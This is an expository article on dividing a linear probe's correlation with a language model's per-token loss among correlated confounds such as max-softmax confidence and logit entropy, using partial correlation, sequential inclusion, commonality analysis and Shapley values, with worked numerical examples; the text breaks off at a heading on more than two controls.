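# Dividing a Probe's Signal among Correlated Confounds with Shapley Values

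## What a probe measures and what a confound adds to it

A probe is a small supervised model trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, output or behaviour. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Their results are hard to interpret because a probe can predict a property from something simpler that correlates with it, such as the length of a question or the confidence of the network's output. Researchers therefore measure these confounds and check how much of the probe's success remains without them. Confounds often overlap, which makes it unclear how much of the lost success to attribute to each. One way to divide it is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

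A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called the activations, or hidden state, at that position. A linear probe takes one such list, h, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results with a constant: s = w·h + b. Training the probe adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose 28 layers each produce 2,048 numbers per token.

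The target can be almost anything with a label. Researchers have probed for parts of speech and for whether an answer is correct. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) probes for whether a character in a story acted intentionally. The target here is a language model's per-token loss, as in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026). Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. A probe for loss is meant to identify, from the activations alone, the tokens on which the model will do badly.

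The output s is the probe's score for a single token. For a continuous target like loss, the probe's success over many tokens is often measured with the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the tokens' ranks by score and their ranks by loss. Suppose four tokens have scores −2, −1, 0.5 and 0.7 and losses 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 4.0. Both lists put the tokens in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, although the Pearson correlation of the original numbers is only 0.74. Ranking suits probes because the units of s are arbitrary and a few very large losses would otherwise dominate the result. The raw signal is the correlation between score and target before any adjustment.

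### What else could produce the score

A probe can get a high raw signal just by recovering how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The activations the probe uses go on to produce the model's output distribution, the list of probabilities for every possible next token, and that distribution already predicts loss. When the probability is spread thinly over many candidates, loss tends to be high whichever one turns out to be right. A high raw signal therefore doesn't by itself show that the network represents its own coming error.

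The spread is then a confound, which is a variable that relates to both the probe's score and the target and so can produce an association between them. A confound becomes a control when a researcher measures it and includes it in the analysis.

Two controls matter most for loss. Max-softmax confidence is the probability of the model's most likely next token. Logit entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is, and for a well-calibrated model it equals the expected loss. Confidence tends to fall as entropy rises, but entropy can also change while confidence stays the same. If the top token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 when fifty others have 0.01 each. Kazei reports that a closely related pair, the average log-probability of the tokens a model emits and the average entropy, is anti-correlated. *Shared circuits predict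 whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair, an answer's log-probability and next-token entropy, as controls.

Output confidence can predict correctness about as well as a probe does. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares the two on generated code using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). For the model DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842 and token entropy, with its sign reversed, reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the log-probability of the answer beat the probe, 0.703 to 0.677. Similar AUCs do not show that the probe is measuring confidence, since two predictors can do equally well on different examples. Testing that requires measuring how much the probe improves predictions that already use confidence.

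The answer also depends on which confounds the researcher considered. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on a logic task to predict whether its eventual answer would be right. The probe reached an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence, so confidence looked like a poor explanation. But question difficulty was a large confound. On 1,164 further questions, token confidence plus simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Difficulty did not explain everything, though. When Kirin held it fixed by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

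Some confounds come from how a dataset was built. Kazei points out that when a benchmark combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after a model's training data ended, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become nearly the same label. His own benchmark adds obscure older questions to separate the two, and he compares every probe with the best of four classifiers given only features of the question. On Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over that baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. The improvement was larger, at 7.4 points, for distinguishing upcoming refusals from confident wrong answers.

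When the data allow it, removing the correlation before training is cleaner than adjusting for it afterward. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They worried that it would partly detect the number of a nearby noun instead, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", so they trained it on a subsample in which the two numbers were independent. Nobody can do quite the same with loss and confidence, because a language model produces them together, so the remaining option is statistical adjustment.

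### Control tasks answer a different question

The word "control" has another use in this literature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or just the probe's ability to learn. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. These tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

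On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The bigger probe's extra 0.1 points on real tags therefore mean little, because it learned random tags almost as well.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method because fixing one tag per word makes "love" either a noun or a verb, which leaves a rather trivial task that does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised network, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

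High selectivity rules out memorisation but not a confound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, which does not follow if there is a confound. For example, a probe for loss might rely only on output confidence. Shuffling the losses at random among the tokens also breaks their relation to confidence, so a probe too simple to memorise the shuffled losses falls to chance. Selectivity is therefore high, even though the probe predicts the real losses only from confidence.

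When a confound has distinct values, shuffling labels only among examples that share a value can also control for that confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates differed by position in the text, so the probes might have inferred only a hidden state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe trained on them can exploit only position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. In general, shuffling labels and testing for confounds are separate checks. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, recommends both a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences alone.

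### Partial correlation

The usual adjustment for a measured confound is the partial correlation: the correlation between probe score and target after removing from each the part that the controls predict linearly. With a single control A it needs only three ordinary correlations:

r(s,y given A) = [r(s,y) − r(s,A) × r(y,A)] / √[(1 − r(s,A)²) × (1 − r(y,A)²)]

The numerator subtracts r(s,A) × r(y,A), the correlation that s and y would have if A were the only link between them. The denominator rescales what is left, because s and y both vary less once A's part is removed.

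With any number of controls the recipe is as follows.

1. Replace the probe scores, the target and every control by their ranks.
2. Regress the ranked probe scores on the ranked controls by least squares, with a constant term, and keep the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values.
3. Regress the ranked target on the same controls and keep those residuals.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

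Steps 2 and 3 are residualisation. For one control, the recipe gives the same number as the formula. The recipe residualises both variables because residualising only the probe score would give the semipartial correlation, which is never larger in absolute value than the partial correlation.

A control can be the score of another probe. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether language models whose activations yield better grammatical parses also do better on grammar tests. The general quality of the hidden states could raise both, so they trained a second probe on a task unrelated to grammar and added its score to the regression as a control. Across 32 models, the coefficient of one grammar probe fell from 0.133 to 0.109, and it was not statistically significant even before the control was added.

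Residualisation can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's hidden states to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then regressed the hidden states on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. On the residuals, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%, and they concluded that format explained the whole separation. But each type of question came from its own dataset, so removing the source had to remove the label as well, whatever the network represents. The drop therefore cannot show whether the probe detected format or reasoning type. The claim that format explains the whole separation has to depend on other evidence, chiefly an experiment in which pushing activations along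 the supposed reasoning directions did not significantly outperform random pushes.

Confidence and loss are not in that position. They correlate without coinciding, and so there is something left to measure after the adjustment.

### A running example

In this invented example, a probe's score s and the per-token loss y have a Spearman correlation of 0.5. Control A is max-softmax confidence, reversed so that a higher value means lower confidence, and it has a correlation of 0.6 with both s and y. Control B is logit entropy, which has a correlation of 0.5 with both s and y. A and B have a correlation of 0.8.

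For A alone the formula gives (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.14 / 0.64, or 0.219. For B alone it gives (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333.

With both controls, the regression must account for the correlation of 0.8 between them. If all the ranked variables are put on a common scale, the weights a and b that best predict s from A and B satisfy a + 0.8b = 0.6 and 0.8a + b = 0.5, which gives a = 0.556 and b = 0.056. Entropy (B) gets a tenth of the weight of confidence (A), although its correlation with the score is nearly as high, because A already predicts most of what B could. The weights for y are identical, since y has the same correlations with the controls. Together A and B account for 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.5 × 0.056 = 0.361 of the variance of s and the same share of the variance of y. They also contribute 0.361 to the correlation of 0.5 between s and y. The partial correlation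 is therefore (0.5 − 0.361) / (1 − 0.361), or 0.217.

| Controls applied | Correlation between s and y | Drop from the raw signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | – |
| A (confidence) | 0.219 | 0.281 |
| B (entropy) | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| A and B | 0.217 | 0.283 |

Controlling for confidence and entropy together reduces the probe's signal by 0.283. Confidence alone accounts for almost all of that reduction and entropy alone for more than half, so their effects overlap. How much of the 0.283 should be attributed to each, and what explains the 0.217 that remains?

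## The quantity that is divided: how much signal a control absorbs

Dividing the 0.283 between confidence and entropy requires first choosing a drop in correlation as the quantity to divide. This is a choice of value function, v(S), which gives the amount of raw signal that the controls in any set S absorb when a researcher applies them together. For the empty set, v is zero. Two controls form three non-empty sets and four controls form 15, so dividing a signal among four controls takes 15 measurements.

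One control can take up several columns of the regression. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) relates measures of separation in a model's activations to how easy the model is to steer, and it controls for the dataset with one column per dataset. Those columns should be added to or removed from S together, because we want to know how much signal the dataset control absorbs as a whole.

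### Five value functions

In the first three formulas, s, y and the controls are ranks rescaled to variance 1. The terms e(s) and e(y) are the residuals from regressing s and y on the controls in S.

- Drop in correlation: v(S) = r(s,y) − r(s,y given S), the raw correlation minus the partial one.
- Drop in covariance: v(S) = cov(s,y) − cov(e(s),e(y)). Since s and y have variance 1, their covariance equals the raw correlation.
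- R-squared of the target on the controls: v(S) = 1 − var(e(y)) / var(y).
- Drop in information: v(S) = I(s;y) − I(s;y given S). Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the loss that comes from knowing the score.
- Drop in held-out performance: v(S) = [Perf(h) − Perf(∅)] − [Perf(h,S) − Perf(S)]. Perf(h,S) is the performance on new data of a probe that receives both the activations h and the controls, Perf(S) that of a probe with only the controls, and Perf(∅) that of a constant guess. The first bracket is what the activations add to nothing, and the second is what they add to the controls.

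The running example already gives the numbers needed for the first two. For confidence (A), the partial correlation was 0.14 / 0.64, where 0.14 is the covariance of the residuals. The covariance drop is therefore 0.5 − 0.14 = 0.360.

| Value function | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | Raw signal | Share absorbed by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in correlation | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.283 | 0.500 | 57% |
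| Drop in covariance | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.500 | 72% |
| Drop in information (nats) | 0.119 | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 83% |

The last row assumes that the variables are jointly normal with the example's correlations. The information is then −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the raw or partial correlation. Without that assumption, a partial correlation does not determine the conditional information. Sample size also matters. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) computes a partial correlation from five trained model variants and presents it as descriptive evidence, not as a formal estimate of conditional information.

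R-squared gives 0.360, 0.250 and 0.361. These values match the covariance drop only because s and y have equal correlations with each control in this example. R-squared measures how well the controls predict the loss and doesn't depend on the probe, so it is a poor guide to how much of the probe's signal the controls absorb. If the probe's score were uncorrelated with confidence, confidence would still explain 36% of the variance of the loss, but the covariance drop would be zero.

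A researcher can also run the regression in the other direction, predicting the activations from a set of interpretable features. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this, then remove one group of features at a time, refit, and record how much the unexplained share of variance rises. They use this method because ordinary probe scores have no common scale. On the speech model wav2vec2, their probes recovered the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but neither score measures how much that property shapes the activations. The rise in unexplained variance puts both properties on one scale, but the quantity it divides is the variance of the activations. A probe for loss might depend on a direction along which the activations vary very little, and this measure would give that direction almost no weight.

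### What a percentage has to name

The running example is the same in every row of the table, but the controls absorb 57%, 72% or 83% of "the raw signal", depending on the value function. A percentage like this can't be interpreted without knowing which value function was used.

The same problem arises with real data. For the small language model GPT-2, Carmichael reports a raw correlation of 0.514 between probe score and loss, which falls to 0.289 after controlling for max-softmax confidence and the activation norm (the length of the activation vector). The correlation drops by 43.8%, but the squared correlation, a common measure of strength of association, drops by 68%. Carmichael's headline figure, that these two controls remove 60.3% of the signal on average across 14 models, uses the unsquared correlation. He also reports that four controls account for about 67%, and warns against comparing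 this with the two-control figures because the controls differ. He does not state the value function behind the 67%, so the scales may differ as well.

The choice of denominator matters as much. In the running example, confidence absorbs 56% of the raw correlation but over 99% of what confidence and entropy absorb together. Adding the drops from controlling for each separately gives 0.448, or 90% of the raw correlation, but this sum counts their overlap twice.

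"Partial Spearman correlation" can mean two different calculations. The recipe in the previous section ranks the variables and then residualises them, but one can also residualise the original values and then rank the residuals. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) used the second calculation in an earlier version but dropped it because the two disagree when the control's relation to the outcome is curved. In that gene-editing study, the outcome levelled off as the control grew. Loss could easily have a curved relation to confidence, so a value function based on partial correlation should specify which calculation it uses.

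### Controls that strengthen the signal

Adding a control can shrink v, although one would expect v to grow. The new control's contribution is then negative, which can happen for very different reasons.

The simplest reason a correlation can rise under a control is rescaling. Suppose the probe's score s and the loss y correlate at 0.4, and a control C correlates at 0.6 with y and at 0 with s. The partial correlation is 0.4 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is 0.1 higher even though C is unrelated to the score. The score still predicts 16% of the loss's original variance, but C has removed 36% of that variance, so the score now accounts for 25% of what remains. The covariance drop is zero, which seems the right value for how much of the probe's signal C absorbs. The information drop is negative, like the correlation drop, because the score explains a larger share of the remaining variance.

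In true suppression, the control hides part of the association between score and target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal case in which one measurement contains a signal plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and another contains only the noise, x₂ = η. Alone, x₂ cannot predict z, but subtracting it from x₁ recovers z exactly. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease might depend on blood pressure and not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better from blood pressure and age together than from blood pressure alone.

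For a probe, the noise could be anything that shifts the score without affecting the loss. Suppose C correlates at 0.6 with s and at 0 with y, and s and y again correlate at 0.4. The formula is symmetric in s and y, so the partial correlation is again 0.5. This time the gain is real, because the corrected score s − 0.6C correlates with the loss at 0.5, so it predicts the loss better than s does. The covariance drop is still zero because C and y are uncorrelated, so it misses this kind of suppression.

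Suppression also changes the covariance when C correlates with the score and the loss in opposite directions. Suppose a probe's score tends to rise through a text while the loss tends to fall because the model has more context. In this example, position in the text correlates at 0.5 with the score and at −0.4 with the loss, and the score and loss correlate at 0.3. The covariance after adjustment is 0.3 − (0.5 × −0.4) = 0.5, and the partial correlation is 0.5 / √(0.75 × 0.84), or 0.63. Position contributes −0.20 on the covariance scale and −0.33 on the correlation scale, because the drift through the text was masking over half of the partial correlation.

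A smaller effect of this kind appears in *Suppression effect of body weight on the association between cigarette smoking*, an analysis of telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. Smoking had a standardised coefficient of −0.061 on telomere length, and −0.072 once the regression included body mass index. The effect through body mass index had the opposite sign, +0.011, and cancelled part of the association when body mass index was left out.

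A control can also absorb signal by itself but make a negative contribution when added to another control. If entropy in the running example correlates with the loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5, it absorbs a covariance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.200 by itself. Confidence alone absorbs 0.360, but the two together absorb only 0.356, because among tokens with equal confidence, the score rises slightly with entropy while the loss falls slightly.

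Either rescaling or suppression can cause a negative contribution, such as that of activation norm in Carmichael's results for the model Pythia 410M. To tell which is the cause, we need the control's separate correlations with the score and the target.

R-squared can never fall when a least-squares regression gains a control, so using it avoids negative contributions. But it measures something different, and the result still depends on the details of the calculation. Wilming and colleagues extend their case to noise that is correlated but not identical in the two measurements. With a noise correlation of 0.8, noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and ordinary least squares fitted to each set of measurements, adding x₂ to x₁ raises R-squared from 0.556 to 0.776, a contribution of +0.22. Wilming and colleagues compute v as the sum of each weight times the measurement's correlation with the target,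 which equals R-squared for least-squares weights. But they scale the best classifier's weights to a total length of 1, which makes the contribution of x₂ −0.22. If they keep the two-measurement classifier's weights for every set instead of refitting, the contribution is exactly 0.

They prefer the zero because they define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That definition is reasonable for explaining which features carry the signal, but +0.22 is more useful to someone deciding which measurements to collect.

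### Adjusting a finished probe or training a new one

All the correlations so far concern the score of a fixed probe. The researcher trains the probe once to predict the loss, then measures how much of the score's correlation with the loss the controls remove. This tests whether the score carries information about the loss beyond the controls. The activations may contain more of this information than the score does, because a probe trained on the loss will use any feature that helps predict it, including an inaccurate estimate of confidence.

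An invented example shows the problem. Let Z be the control, u some other property of the token, and n noise, all independent with variance 1. The loss is y = 2Z + u. The activations contain two readable quantities, u and a noisy copy of the control, Z + n. The best linear probe for y has the score Z + n + u. Removing Z leaves n + u in the score and u in the loss, and these correlate at 0.71. The correlation is below 1 because n stays in the score, even though the activations contain u exactly.

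Retraining with the control as an extra input avoids this. The probe gets Z directly, so it ignores the noisy copy and learns 2Z + u without error. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *Conditional probing* to compare a layer's activations with a baseline B, such as the identity of the word. They train one probe on B and the activations and another on B and a vector of zeros, then subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. The difference measures how much the activations add beyond the baseline.

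The more common comparison trains one probe on the activations and another on B, then subtracts one score from the other. This can mislead when the activations and B contain different information. Suppose the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. A probe trained on them would score lower than one trained on the word's identity, because most words are unambiguous, even though the activations add exactly the information that the word's identity lacks.

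When performance is the negative of the probe's average log loss, the result estimates what Hewitt and colleagues define as conditional V-information. V is the family of functions the probe may use, such as linear ones. The V-entropy H(y|B) is the lowest expected log loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting y from B, and the conditional V-information is H(y|B) − H(y|B,h). Ordinary mutual information would be a poor choice because it doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version.

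On ELMo, Hewitt and colleagues used the network's input word embeddings as the baseline and measured part-of-speech information in the two layers above. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, and conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The difference between the methods, 0.02 bits in the first layer and 0.04 in the second, is information that the embedding has and the layer lacks. So half of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first arose because it had lost more of the embedding's information. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, part-of-speech information that was not in the embedding lasted into much deeper layers than plain subtraction suggested. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

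In theory, conditional V-information cannot be negative, since a probe can always ignore an extra input. A control's contribution can be negative, because v is the difference between what the activations add without the control and what they add with it. Measured values can also violate the theory. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, plain subtraction gave 0.18 bits and conditional probing gave 0.17, as if adding the embedding had made the probe slightly worse. Imperfect training or rounding could produce that. Differences this small matter when a researcher wants to divide v among controls. The division also takes a lot of compute, because four controls form 16 sets, each with its own pair of probes.

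A third approach tests whether the activations alone can predict what the controls miss by changing the probe's training target. Carmichael regresses the loss on max-softmax confidence and activation norm and labels each token by whether its loss was higher than the regression predicted. He then trains a linear probe on the labels and evaluates it with the partial Spearman correlation, using the same two controls. In the invented case, a probe trained on the part of the loss that Z doesn't explain would learn u, undiluted by noise.

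That differs from the question behind conditional probing. Suppose the activations contain only the sum Z + u. A probe that also receives Z can subtract it and recover u exactly. A probe without Z has only the sum, which correlates with u at 0.71. The partial correlation between that probe's output and u, controlling for Z, is 1, because controlling for Z removes it from the sum. This evaluation is fair when anyone using the probe would also have the control, as with confidence.

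Changing the training target also changes what "raw signal" means. Carmichael describes no other linear probe for the main measurements, so the 0.514 for GPT-2 is apparently the correlation between loss and the score of a probe trained to predict something else. A probe trained directly on the loss might well have a higher raw correlation, which would change the percentage absorbed.

### Removing a confound versus modelling it

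Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version of the dilution in the invented case. They assume that the outcome is the sum of an effect of the network's input X, such as a brain scan, and an effect of a covariate Z, such as age. A network that sees only X learns the effect of X plus its best guess of the effect of Z. Many methods then subtract the part of the prediction that Z can predict. The result is uncorrelated with Z but still wrong, because the errors in the guess remain. In the invented case, the network's guess of 2Z is Z + n, and n remains after the subtraction.

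Forcing the predictions to be unrelated to Z during training does not solve the problem when part of the input's effect comes from Z, as when age changes the brain and that change affects the outcome. The constraint then removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to estimate.

They instead include Z in the model by refitting the network's last layer with the covariates as additional terms. They tested this by predicting heavy drinking from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They resampled the training data so that age was associated with drinking, then tested on data where it was not. The ordinary network's AUC fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Including age recovered most of the loss, but only when the last layer was trained on different people from the rest of the network.

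This is a reason to be careful when using a probe score "cleaned" of confidence as a detector. A partial correlation is less exposed to this problem because it also removes the controls from the loss. If the controls linearly explain everything the score and the loss have in common, the noise left in the score is uncorrelated with what is left of the loss, and the partial correlation is zero. If some real signal remains, the noise can make it look too small.

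The causal side of the argument doesn't transfer, because age affects the brain, whereas a language model's confidence results from its activations. Pfeuffer and colleagues also found in simulations that they could not recover an image's separate effect when the image encoded the covariate perfectly. A language model's last layers determine its confidence, so they come close to encoding it perfectly. The ambiguity affects how their model splits its prediction between image and covariate, but not the prediction itself. Conditional probing compares only predictions, so it still works in those layers.

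## Why a control's share depends on when it is added

Once a researcher has chosen a value function v, the obvious way to divide the total is sequential inclusion, which adds the controls to the regression one at a time and credits each with the extra signal it absorbs. This credit is the control's marginal contribution, v with the control minus v without it, given the controls already in the regression.

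In the running example, v is the drop in correlation. If confidence (A) is added first, the correlation falls from 0.500 to 0.219, so confidence gets 0.281. Adding entropy (B) then lowers it to 0.217, so entropy gets 0.001. If entropy is added first, the correlation falls from 0.500 to 0.333, so entropy gets 0.167. Adding confidence then lowers it to 0.217, so confidence gets 0.116.

| Ordering | Share of A (confidence) | Share of B (entropy) | Total |
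|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.281 | 0.001 | 0.283 |
| B, then A | 0.116 | 0.167 | 0.283 |

(The first row differs from its total by 0.001 because of rounding.) Both rows use the same data and value function, but entropy accounts for half a percent of the total in one and 59% in the other.

Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, observes that researchers often add covariates in sequence to account for their effect on a coefficient, and calls this problematic when the covariates correlate with one another. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, added covariates in sequence when testing whether days of drinking predict the use of eleven inhalants in a US survey of 56,705 people. After adjustment for demographic and health variables, one more drinking day per week was associated with a relative increase of about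 9% to 23% in the chance of having used each inhalant. Adding marijuana use reduced all of these increases and left four statistically non-significant. Then adding seven hallucinogens reduced them only slightly further.

The larger drop after adding marijuana doesn't establish that marijuana is the bigger confounder, because the hallucinogens were added second. If the same people tend to use both, controlling for marijuana had already produced much of the reduction that controlling for the hallucinogens could have. Press doesn't divide the reduction among the groups, and treats the steady decline as a warning that unmeasured confounders might reduce the association further.

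### Why the total stays the same

For three controls added in the order A, B, C, the marginal contributions are

[v(A) − v(∅)] + [v(A,B) − v(A)] + [v(A,B,C) − v(A,B)] = v(A,B,C)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to v of the full set (v of the empty set is zero). Any other ordering passes through different intermediate sets but ends at the same full set, so the total is the same. This holds for every value function, including those that allow negative contributions. The remainder is the raw signal minus this total, so it can't depend on the ordering either. If a researcher retrains the probes for each ordering, the totals may differ slightly, but only because training is noisy.

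*Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) shows the same thing with R-squared. Two predictors together explained 87.39% of a response's variance. Removing the first predictor's overlap from the second before fitting raised the first one's coefficient. This changed only how credit was divided between the predictors, since the regression still explained 87.39% of the variance.

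### When the order matters

The order matters whenever a control's marginal contribution changes with the controls already present. With two controls, the difference between A's share when first and its share when last is

v(A) − [v(A,B) − v(B)] = v(A) + v(B) − v(A,B)

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the gap is the same for both controls. In the running example, adding confidence second instead of first lowers its share by 0.165 and raises entropy's share by the same amount.

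With more controls, the order in which they are added affects their shares unless each control's marginal contribution is the same whichever others are already in. That contribution depends on which controls were added earlier, but not on their order. So although four controls can be added in 24 orders, each has at most eight different marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other three, including the empty set.

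The gap depends heavily on the correlation between the two controls, A and B. The next table varies that correlation and keeps all the others in the running example fixed. Real variables could have any of the correlations in the table, since the fixed ones allow values from about −0.18 to 0.98. The first-in shares are always 0.281 for A and 0.167 for B, because neither depends on the other control.

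| Correlation of A and B | Total | A last | B last | Gap, correlation drop | Gap, covariance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.448 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.186 | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.197 |
| 0.7 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.016 | 0.151 | 0.237 |
| 0.8 | 0.283 | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.249 |
| 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.156 | 0.242 |

The gap grows until the correlation between entropy and confidence reaches 0.833, then shrinks. At 0.833, entropy adds nothing after confidence. Above that, entropy's regression weight turns negative, although its own correlations with the score and the loss are positive. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition for this kind of suppression: the correlation between two predictors exceeds the weaker one's correlation with the outcome divided by the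 stronger one's. Here that ratio is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.833. When the correlation is above this ratio, higher entropy goes with both a lower score and a lower loss among tokens with equal confidence. This is a new source of correlation between score and loss, so entropy again absorbs a little signal when it is added last.

The variance inflation factor, a common check for correlated predictors, won't reveal that point. It measures how much the correlation between predictors inflates the variance of a coefficient estimate, and for two predictors it equals 1 / (1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.833 it is only 3.3, below the usual warning level of 5 that Tarhan gives in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Variance Partitioning*. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* points out that the factor does not account for how strongly each predictor relates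 to the outcome, which suppression depends on.

### Uncorrelated controls

In the 0.3 row, the controls are correlated, but their order doesn't affect their shares under the correlation drop because two effects cancel. Adding a control later makes it absorb less because it overlaps with earlier controls, but rescaling by the shrinking variance makes it absorb more.

Uncorrelated controls don't overlap, but their shares still depend on order because of the rescaling. Suppose s and y correlate at 0.5, and two uncorrelated controls each correlate at 0.4 with both. The first control added lowers the correlation to (0.5 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.405, a drop of 0.095. The second lowers it to (0.5 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.265, a further drop of 0.140. Whichever control is added second therefore gets a share almost 50% larger, even though the two are interchangeable. Each removes the same 0.16 of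 covariance, but the second removes it when less variance is left, so the correlation falls further.

Under the covariance drop, each control gets 0.16 in either order. When controls are uncorrelated, the remaining covariance is r(s,y) minus r(s,C) × r(y,C) for each control C, so each control removes the same amount whenever it is added. An order effect under the covariance drop therefore always means that the controls are correlated. Under the correlation drop, an order effect can occur even when the controls are uncorrelated, and correlated controls don't always produce one.

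### Unique and shared parts

A researcher can also avoid choosing an order by reporting the overlap separately. Psychologists usually call this commonality analysis, and neuroscientists and ecologists call it variance partitioning or variation partitioning. A control's unique part is its share when the researcher adds it last. The shared part of two controls is v(A) + v(B) − v(A,B), the same expression as the gap above.

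| Part | Formula | Value | Percentage of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to A | v(A,B) − v(B) | 0.116 | 41% |
| Unique to B | v(A,B) − v(A) | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Shared | v(A) + v(B) − v(A,B) | 0.165 | 58.5% |

With two controls, order only changes which one gets the shared 0.165. The control added first gets the 0.165 plus its unique part, and the second gets only its unique part.

The shared part is a difference between values of v, and it is negative whenever two controls together absorb more than the sum of what each absorbs alone. The uncorrelated controls above have a shared part of −0.045 from rescaling alone. The usual diagram of overlapping circles can't show a negative shared part because it represents that part as an area.

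With R-squared, which involves no rescaling, the cause is suppression. Wilming and colleagues give the case of a noisy signal and a separate measurement of the noise. If the signal and noise have equal variance, the noisy signal alone explains half of the signal's variance, the noise alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The unique part is then 1 for the noisy signal and 0.5 for the noise, and the shared part is −0.5. *Synergy, suppression and immorality* (2015) defines suppression through a negative shared term in information instead of variance, so the idea also applies to categorical variables such as the source dataset.

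Unique parts can be negative too. Tarhan partitioned brain responses to videos of everyday actions between the body parts involved in each action and the body parts visible on screen, and measured performance on held-out data. In several brain regions, the unique part for involvement was negative. Tarhan attributes this to overfitting. Involvement alone took up 20 columns of the regression, the variance inflation factors averaged 129, and the negative values disappeared when R-squared was computed on the data used for fitting. A probe researcher who measures unique parts by the drop in held-out performance could also get negative values. Tarhan also writes that negative values should never occur in theory. That is true for unique parts of ordinary R-squared, but shared parts can be negative even without estimation error, as the −0.5 above shows.

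### More than two controls

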